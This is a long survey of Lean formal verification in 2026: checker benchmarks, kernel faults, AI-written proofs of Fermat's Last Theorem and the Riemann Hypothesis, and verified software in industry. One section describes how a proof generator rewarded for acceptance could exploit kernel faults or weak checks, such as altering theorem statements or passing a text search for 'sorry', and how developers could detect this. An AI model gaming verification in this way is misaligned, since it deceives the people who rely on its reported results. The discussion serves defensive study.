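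Some challenges require an answer as well as a proof. For example, a challenge might leave a gap for whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The solution is supposed to fill the gap with "true" or "false" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A generator could instead fill the gap with the hypothesis itself, since any statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this because the proof is valid and the answer has the required type. Lean's developers therefore insist on an additional verifier, possibly a person, for any challenge with such a gap.

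#### Several checkers

Running additional checkers takes little processor time. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026, including con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. On Mathlib, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time, lean4lean 40, con-leche 17, nanoda 16 and con-ron just under 10. A user could run all five on the whole library in less than two hours. The fastest entry, nano-lean, took about a minute.

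The Arena gives each checker 97 invalid proofs to reject and 150 valid ones to accept. The official kernel judged all of them correctly. Nanoda rejected every invalid proof and accepted 148 of the valid ones, but couldn't process the other two. In January 2026, participants in a discussion of the project opened by Breitner (2026), *Lean Kernel Arena*, noted that nanoda was still accepting one invalid test. *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena's page on the checker, explains that a crash also counts as a rejection. A crash does keep a false proof out, but it doesn't show that nanoda found the error.

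Con-leche and con-ron accepted no invalid proofs and rejected no valid ones, but each declined to judge three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. Declining is safe, but it limits which proofs a user can check.

The Arena's results also suggest that the checkers' errors are not independent. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. They made 29 such errors in total, an average of 0.3 per proof, but one proof got past six checkers. Two pairs among those six have almost identical names and presumably share code, but even then at least four separate projects made the same mistake. Some of Lean's rules are evidently easier to get wrong than others.

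Writing a checker in a different programming language does not make it independent either. Con-leche and con-ron have the same totals. On one corner case, where the Arena counts neither verdict as wrong, only they and two checkers with related names accepted the proof, which suggests that they share a design. If so, agreement between con-leche and con-ron is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and nanoda.

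These scores measure how checkers handle known faults. Developers can download most of the tests and fix their checkers until they pass, so a perfect score is weak evidence about faults the tests don't cover.

#### Verified checkers

One could also prove a checker correct instead of comparing it with others, which is the long-term aim of lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one. Because the checker is written in Lean, theorems about its behavior can be stated and proved in Lean too. It could check all of Mathlib and was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

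The proof is unfinished. The abstract of *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, a 2026 POPL workshop talk, reports that Carneiro has verified large parts of the checker, but some questions about Lean's logic remain open. Lean4lean had the July fault while the proof was incomplete. A complete proof would presumably have exposed it, because nobody can prove that a checker enforces every rule when it skips one.

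Such a proof would depend on a correct formal description of Lean's rules, and it would not cover the runtime, where the memory fault was. De Bruijn's doubt about checkers that verify themselves also applies, although other checkers can examine the proof.

Strict checkers can also reject valid proofs. In the Lean Kernel Arena, lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but also seven of the 150 valid ones. According to the Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, the checker tests whether Lean's built-in definitions match the ones it expects, so its verdict can depend on the version of Lean it was built for.

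### When acceptance is the reward

Kumar's "disproof" and Selsam's reports made faults in the checkers public. A generator rewarded for every accepted proof may learn to exploit the same faults unnoticed. It may not need a fault in the kernel, because developers can save time during training by using a weaker check than they would for a published result.

A weak check might compile the file, look for error messages and search the text for `sorry`. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have passed this check. A valid proof of a theorem that the generator had changed would also pass, unless the developers compared the theorem's statement with the original. Some developers do compare statements, including those of Pythagoras-Prover, and the script behind the vericoding benchmark searched for known tricks. But searching for known tricks does not protect against new ones that a generator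 discovers.

The last stage of Pythagoras-Prover's training left much of the data unchecked by Lean, and about one in eight of the sampled proofs was invalid. These were probably ordinary mistakes, since the model earned no reward for them, but rewarding it for passing such a weak check could have raised the share of invalid proofs.

The searches of 2026 showed that strong models can find and exploit faults in kernels, but not how often a prover does so by accident during training. Developers can investigate this by saving the proofs that earned rewards, running them through Comparator with current versions of several checkers, and counting the failures. A good place to start would be a sudden jump in the acceptance rate, or one short pattern that "solves" many unrelated problems.

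The full check may take too much compute to run on every attempt, since Comparator compiles and exports two files before the kernel checks anything. Developers could use the quick check first and run Comparator only on the proofs that pass, which are usually a small minority on hard problems. They could also keep a second checker out of training, but this helps less if both checkers have the same fault. Nanoda and Lean's kernel shared the August fault, so a generator that learned to exploit it on one checker could have used the same trick on the other.

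## Case records of very large machine-written proofs

According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramids grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 and then led a project to check every step with proof assistants. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of proof scripts, or about 25,000 lines per work-year.

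By 2026, AI systems were writing formal proofs on this scale in weeks. Hales mentions Josef Urban's January report of 130,000 lines of formal topology produced in two weeks. In March, Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions. It had about 500,000 lines, like the Kepler proof, but pruning later reduced it to about 200,000. The length of a machine-written proof is therefore a poor measure of how hard the theorem is.

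### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Anthropic had its model Claude write the known proof in Lean. Dozens of Claude agents began on August 7, 2026, and finished on August 17. The company announced the result in September.

The proof derives a contradiction:

1. A solution of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ would give rise to a peculiar elliptic curve, the Frey curve.
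2. By Wiles's argument, this curve corresponds to a *modular form*, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
3. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's turns this function into a much simpler modular form.
4. No modular form that simple exists, so there is no solution either.

Each step depends on decades of theory, much of which nobody had formalized. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives the final size as 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines, of which some 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate. During the run, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally told the agents which tasks to do first. The agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from two older formalization projects, including one that Buzzard leads.

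The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me maintains a map of theorem statements and the links between them. An agent picks a statement and proves it assuming certain simpler statements hold, while other agents work on those.

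Agents usually checked whether a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. These reviews saved effort, but the correctness of the final proof does not depend on them, because Lean would have rejected any proof of a false lemma.

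Checking theorems one at a time can miss circular reasoning. If the proof of A assumes B and the proof of B assumes A, each passes its own check, but together they prove nothing. When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, a Claude agent therefore told the team that the real test was still to come. That test would recompile everything from source, match each proof to its statement, and confirm that no dependencies were circular. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It passed Comparator and nanoda, and it proves the statement already in Mathlib.

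Buzzard recalls in Xena that he tried to compile the proof himself, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company let him use a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. Anyone can check a formal proof in principle, but few mathematicians have a computer like that.

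Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do. In comments that Anthropic published, he said that machine-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on, since this one has many layers that depend on each other. Mathlib would not accept the code in its present form.

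### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water. A long-standing question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found such a breakdown in a fluid acted on by an outside force. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about the progress he and Levent Alpöge had made, and that Lean played a major role in both projects. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop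 the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalize and verify it. Very little of those 17 hours needs to be spent on kernel checking. Lean's *Checker "official"* lists a running time of 11.2 minutes for a proof about the Navier–Stokes and related Euler equations, a third of the time it takes to check Mathlib.

Journalists disagree about whether OpenAI answered the original question. TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* describes the problem as solved by AI, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) describes the result as a controversial solution of one case.

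Both descriptions are defensible because of how the Clay Institute worded the problem. A solver may prove either that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts, or that some flow breaks down, possibly under a smooth force the solver chooses. A forced breakdown can therefore satisfy the official wording, if the force meets certain conditions, without showing whether an unforced fluid ever breaks down. Lean can confirm a theorem about a forced fluid, but people have to decide whether that theorem answers the intended question.

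Lean also can't establish who deserves the credit. Infobae reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticizing OpenAI for rushing to announce the result without citing earlier work.

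### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

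A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected proofs, hypotheses and statements in 14 other papers. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did.

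This is only very weak evidence that checked papers are more reliable. The three papers shared one error, so they count as one event. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a random error would have occurred in that group about 55% of the time. Even three independent errors would all have occurred there about 17% of the time.

The two groups also differ in other ways. OpenAI did not choose at random which papers to formalize, and some subjects are much easier to formalize because Mathlib already covers them. If formalization failed because a proof was wrong, the paper would have ended up in the group without Lean code. Readers may also have searched that group harder for errors. A controlled comparison would randomly select half of a set of finished papers for formalization and have referees look for errors in both halves without knowing which was which.

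Even among the roughly 290 papers with Lean code, about 38 omit their main theorem from that code. Buzzard's example is a paper with a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers this result impressive, but it is not the conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed it was.

Readers of the papers without formal proofs have to rely on the text. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Buzzard looked at 30 number theory papers and found seven relevant, only one of which had been formally verified.

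### The Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

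Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. The archive contains 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge claimed to have proved both the original hypothesis and a generalized version for *Dirichlet L-functions*, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

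The approach goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. His proof uses polynomials that have the same zero many times, and these have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute in a long chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

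Maier points out that the release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, but readers who wondered about the motive could check the proof. Hindustan Times expected checking to take weeks, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the original hypothesis the next day. The communities organized their statement around the four questions Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

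#### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns an arbitrary value at 1, and the exclusion keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

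The definition of the zeta function is much longer, but mathematicians had written and tested it before anyone had a proof they wanted others to accept. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report using the same theory to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet's about primes, which is a good test of the definition.

Volunteers also combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is about 0.577. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. A reader who does not trust Mathlib's zeta function can read this statement instead, since it involves only divisors and logarithms.

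#### Does the code compile?

Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof. One build took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Maier reports that volunteers confirmed the Mathlib files in the archive were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition in them. A second build, isolated from the network and the rest of the machine, produced the same export.

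#### Does it prove exactly that statement?

The communities wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. They then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using Comparator and a similar function in con-leche, and the statements were the same in both checks. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a text search found no `sorry` and no code that bypasses the kernel.

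#### Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

This question needed care after the summer's false proofs, especially because some of Alpöge's code bypasses Lean's front-end checks, so only the kernel can catch a mistake. The communities therefore ran several checkers on the exported proof. Con-leche and con-ron come with a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. ITHome also names two other checkers, Tenet and tenet-jvm.

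| Checker | Written in | Result for the original proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Accepted every module; a run on the full export was unfinished on November 22 |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted, five modules only after a higher limit on computation |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted |
| con-ron | Rust | Accepted |
| Tenet | C# | Accepted |
| tenet-jvm | Java | Accepted |

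The reported running times are hard to reconcile. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives about 28 minutes for nanoda and just over three minutes for con-leche in Sutherland's tests. But con-leche takes 17 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, which is a seventh as long as this proof, and Maier writes that the unfinished runs take many hours. The short times may come from many processors working in parallel.

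The communities declared "full confidence" while some checks were still running. On the morning of November 22, Comparator had not finished its kernel checks on the main proof, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for them. A few days later, Comparator accepted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, so the case no longer depends on those checks.

#### The Clay Institute

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that any award must wait until formal verification is complete. He also called the announcement historic. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians.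 Under those rules, Alpöge could not receive the prize before the end of 2028, even if formal checkers accept his proof.

### What people understood

Nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end when the communities certified it. Mint (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), the subjects he had not mastered included higher-rank automorphic forms, a kind of highly symmetric function. In a footnote to his announcement, he warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

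He had also written that a version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long, and many reports repeated the figure. Three days later he said the figure was a joke. Nobody needed to correct the certificate, because no checker had relied on the note. Alpöge agreed with critics of the code, writing that it was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

Volunteers looking for the essential argument in the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, ITHome reports, while the rest builds the necessary tools, many of them established theory that Mathlib lacks. Deleting everything that the main theorems did not use reduced the code by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The proof was long mainly because it took a roundabout route, which deleting unused code could not shorten.

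On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, which Claude had written under their direction. One, at about 300,000 lines, is meant to be readable. The other is as compact as possible, with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for steps to simplify, and then packed the result into definitions again. In places he needed a new argument. The compact version compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer once Mathlib is in place, so checking it no longer requires special hardware.

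Simplifying a proof like this would be risky without a checker, because any shortcut might introduce an error that nobody notices. With Lean, Sernau and Claude could make drastic changes to an argument that no person fully understood and check whether the result was still a proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version by computer on November 26 and that the tools found no errors. The compact version has 76,000 lines, which makes it much shorter than the Kepler proof. The 17 million lines were specific to one version, and the Fermat proof may well shrink too.

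Explanations for human readers are taking longer. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write an account of the ideas, which had 265 pages on November 22 and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his 15-step outline of the argument, along with two explanations of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent mathematician has reviewed either long version in full. They could therefore contain mistakes even if the formal proof is correct, because Lean checked only the code.

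Other systems are already extending the method. On November 29, Axiom announced a formal proof of the corresponding statement for a wider family of zeta functions. Like Alpöge's proof, it compiles in Lean, but it relies on three extra axioms that represent theorems from the literature. Until people confirm that these axioms match the cited theorems, the result is less certain than Alpöge's.

James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, told reporters he was "super excited" by the solution but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI.

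### Success rates and cost

The Fermat and Riemann cases show that an opaque generator can produce checked results at this level, since one accepted proof of a faithful statement is enough to establish that. They do not show how often it would succeed on comparable problems. Even if Claude had tried only one famous open problem, one success in one try would be compatible with any success rate above about 2.5%. Successes also get more publicity than failures. If 100 teams each had a 1% chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed 63% of the time, and the public would hear mostly about that team.

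OpenAI's collection is more informative, because the company disclosed roughly how many problems it tried. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this is not a success rate, because one family may cover several problems, the company left out results it considered minor, and many of the published proofs remain unchecked. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Jiang and colleagues likewise warn that the individual cases in their survey do not provide an estimate of success across the field.

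The total costs are just as uncertain. Claude generated about six billion tokens, or pieces of text, for the Fermat proof, roughly 460 for every line of finished Lean. A line of code seldom needs more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the output must have been reasoning, messages and discarded attempts. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000. The Kepler project's 20 work-years would cost $2 million at an assumed $100,000 each. The two figures are hard to compare because the theorems are different and the Fermat figure leaves out the cost of the text the agents read, the salaries of the people involved, and the work of the more than 700 people who built Mathlib.

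24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed OpenAI had spent about $15 million on the search for the Navier–Stokes result, and that OpenAI rejected their accusations. This is the only figure for the result's computing cost. Reports on the Riemann proof say much about its length but little about the cost of finding it, and the volunteers who checked it were unpaid.

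Individuals can already produce smaller formalizations. Anthropic researchers pooled three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Their agents took three days.

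## Observations of verified software in use

After its proof is accepted, a verified program, unlike a theorem, has to run for years on real hardware alongside unverified code. Its users then discover which failures the proof did not prevent. Most evidence of how verified programs behave in use comes from before 2026, when experts wrote the proofs by hand.

### Two programs verified by hand

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among all the others. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) The research group that built it, Trustworthy Systems, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and takes up 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 27 for each line of code. The whole project, from design to verification, took about 25 person-years.

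The team proved that a shorter, more abstract specification allows everything the C code does. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, provided that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of startup code work correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the need to assume that the compiler is correct by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules.

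Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification uncovered another 144. The early users had not tested the kernel heavily, so these counts are weak evidence of how proof compares with a serious testing effort. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly to cover code that the proof assumes to be correct.

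The second program, CompCert, is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. It was put through an unusually hard test with Csmith, a University of Utah tool that generates random C programs. Csmith's developers compile each program with several compilers and compare the results. By 2011 they had reported 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used.

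The testers spent about six CPU-years on CompCert. Six of the errors they found were in its front end, the first stage of translation, which nobody had verified. Two more arose because CompCert's description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number, although the next tool in the chain caught the mistake. In a passage that seL4 quotes, the testers call it striking that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs they had found in every other compiler. A compiler does most of its optimizing in the middle end, which contained 49 of the 79 GCC bugs. GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert, so comparing totals would be unfair, but size alone hardly explains why CompCert's bugs were all outside the verified part.

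Later tests did find problems deeper inside CompCert. In a reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a post on the compiler researcher John Regehr's blog, someone who appears to be CompCert's main developer recalls adding a larger integer type, after which Csmith found several missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. This does not contradict the theorem, because a compiler that stops has not produced wrong code, but it is still a nuisance for anyone who needs the program.

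### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when machines fail and messages are lost. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with faulty network traffic and files, and found 16 bugs.

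| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim worked correctly only if one call to the operating system returned a client's entire request, which often happens but is not guaranteed. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. An old update could arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one. A client could then see the answer to a question but not the question itself.

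The parts with bugs were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny share of the trusted base. Their small size makes them easier to test, and a toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues used on them detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many such bugs.

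Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objects to that last comparison and asks which technique yields the most reliable software for the same resources. This is the right question, but the study cannot answer it because the three systems were research prototypes built by verification specialists, who might have achieved a great deal by spending the same years on testing. The study does show where to look for the remaining bugs, and the experience of the seL4 and CompCert teams is consistent with that finding.

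### lean-zip

The first prominent test of AI-verified software involved lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude produce it with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the project was sizable.

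The main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing the result returns the original data. The first version applied only to data under one gigabyte. De Moura explains that this limit had no practical purpose and only made the proof easier for Claude. According to Lean (2026), by June a new version had replaced the one-gigabyte limit with whatever output limit the caller sets.

This theorem alone does not guarantee a useful compressor, because a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy it too. It also does not imply that lean-zip can open files made by other programs. The tests and further proofs about the compression format cover that.

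*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the library by *fuzzing*, running a program on large numbers of random or deliberately damaged inputs. The tester first deleted all theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent, also Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library nearly 106 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code and two faults outside it.

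One bug was in the archive parser, about which no theorems had been proved. The header of a ZIP file gives the amount of data that follows, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far beyond them. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this fault, so it affected other Lean programs too.

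A 156-byte ZIP file could also trigger this fault, because the parser passed the false size along. If a specification had barred the parser from requesting more memory than the file could justify, proving that the parser met it would have required a check that blocked both attacks.

The good result is not all due to the theorems. Lean is a memory-safe language, so an unverified Lean program would probably have avoided most memory errors too. The main theorem also rules out wrong answers, which fuzzing is worse at detecting than crashes. Running the same attack on an unverified compression library in Lean would show how much the proofs added.

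### AI-written proofs in industry

The clearest case of AI-written proofs reaching a product is SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announced complete proofs for two new components in Rust. They are SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a way of exchanging keys that should withstand quantum computers. Preview versions of Windows already use them. The work has three parts:

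1. Agents help to translate the public standard into Lean, keeping close to its structure. People compare the two, and the team runs the Lean version on official test values.
2. Engineers write the Rust code for speed, as they would without a proof. The tool Aeneas translates it into Lean.
3. Agents write proofs that the translated code matches the standard, and Lean checks them.

Microsoft still has to trust Aeneas and small, hand-reviewed descriptions of special processor instructions. An automatically generated dashboard shows what each theorem assumes and guarantees, so a cryptographer who doesn't use Lean can notice when a theorem is too weak.

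The same arrangement is supposed to solve the maintenance problem. Engineers change their code constantly, and in older projects somebody had to repair the proofs by hand afterward. Now the tools retranslate the changed code and rerun the proofs, and agents repair those that fail. A failed proof may also mean that the change introduced a bug. Lean quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Microsoft writes that work which used to take specialists months is now much faster, but gives no hours or costs. The proofs are also too new for anyone to know how repairs will go over several years.

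Amazon Web Services also has verified components in production, though AI played a smaller role in them, according to published accounts. One is Cedar, which decides whether a user may access a resource in the cloud. Another is SampCert, which adds carefully calculated random noise to statistics so that nobody can infer an individual's data from them. SampCert has over 12,000 lines of Lean proof, and it generates one important kind of noise more than twice as fast as the library diffprivlib, so verified code need not be slow.

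Other projects have working code but are not clearly in everyday use:

- *libshrincs* (2026) is a C library written by hand to find out what quantum-resistant cryptography for Bitcoin could look like. Its developers say that proving both its correctness and its security would have been prohibitively difficult until the language models of 2026.
- Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, verified production cryptographic code within an Ethereum Foundation project. They used the provers Aristotle and Aleph.
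- F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports a memory manager for the language OCaml, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof, all written by agents.
- Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, had agents choose what to verify in three existing codebases, with almost no human work. They proved over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

The autopilot bugs are better evidence than the 1,200 theorems, because the agent chose which theorems to prove and could have chosen easy ones. A bug in flight software is useful to know about no matter how it was found.

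### Does verification still cost ten times as much?

De Moura told Superinteressante in October 2026 (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

His figure of ten times was roughly right for seL4, a pioneering project, but is probably too high for a repeat. Writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years and the proof about 20, or nine times as much. About nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and without them the factor is five. The team expected a second kernel of this kind to need two person-years for the code and six for the proof, a factor of three.

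The best recent figure comes from Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, who used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Lean reports that the work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. At 21 working days a month, that is about four to five times as fast. If verification costs ten times as much as the program, reducing that cost by the same factor would still leave it at least twice as high as the program's. The comparison depends on Sergey's guess at how long the work would have taken by hand. He also still had to supply the harder ideas himself, including a strategy for handling function calls that took two days.

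In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), Adam Langley describes writing a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a compression format. Part of the program builds a table that specifies how many bits to read next. He wanted to prove, among other things, that every entry leads to a valid position in the table and that every position can be reached. Language models proved these properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

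The models had to change Langley's table-building code first, because its style made proofs difficult. He also reports that his decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one. He suspects that proof effort may grow too fast in larger systems for even current models to keep up.

A cost ratio can also mislead when both costs are falling. Adding a proof to a VeriContest program still multiplied the cost by about ten, but the increase was less than two dollars. A buyer cares more about that increase, and about how much a bug would cost, than about the ratio. The two-dollar figure excludes the review of specifications, where Microsoft now concentrates its human effort.

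A team can therefore no longer use De Moura's factor of ten to decide whether a proof is worth the effort. For a short function with a clear specification, the proof can take less time than discussing it. For a large system, the team would need to know the hours spent over several years on the code, the specification, the proof and its repair, and nobody has yet published those figures.

The conventional software used in verification must also be able to handle large programs. Lean's tools for turning a program into conditions to prove used to slow down disproportionately as programs grew. A new Lean framework reportedly removes this slowdown on a test program. Without it, verifying something as large as the messaging app Signal, which a public project is attempting, would be too slow.

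### Which components get verified

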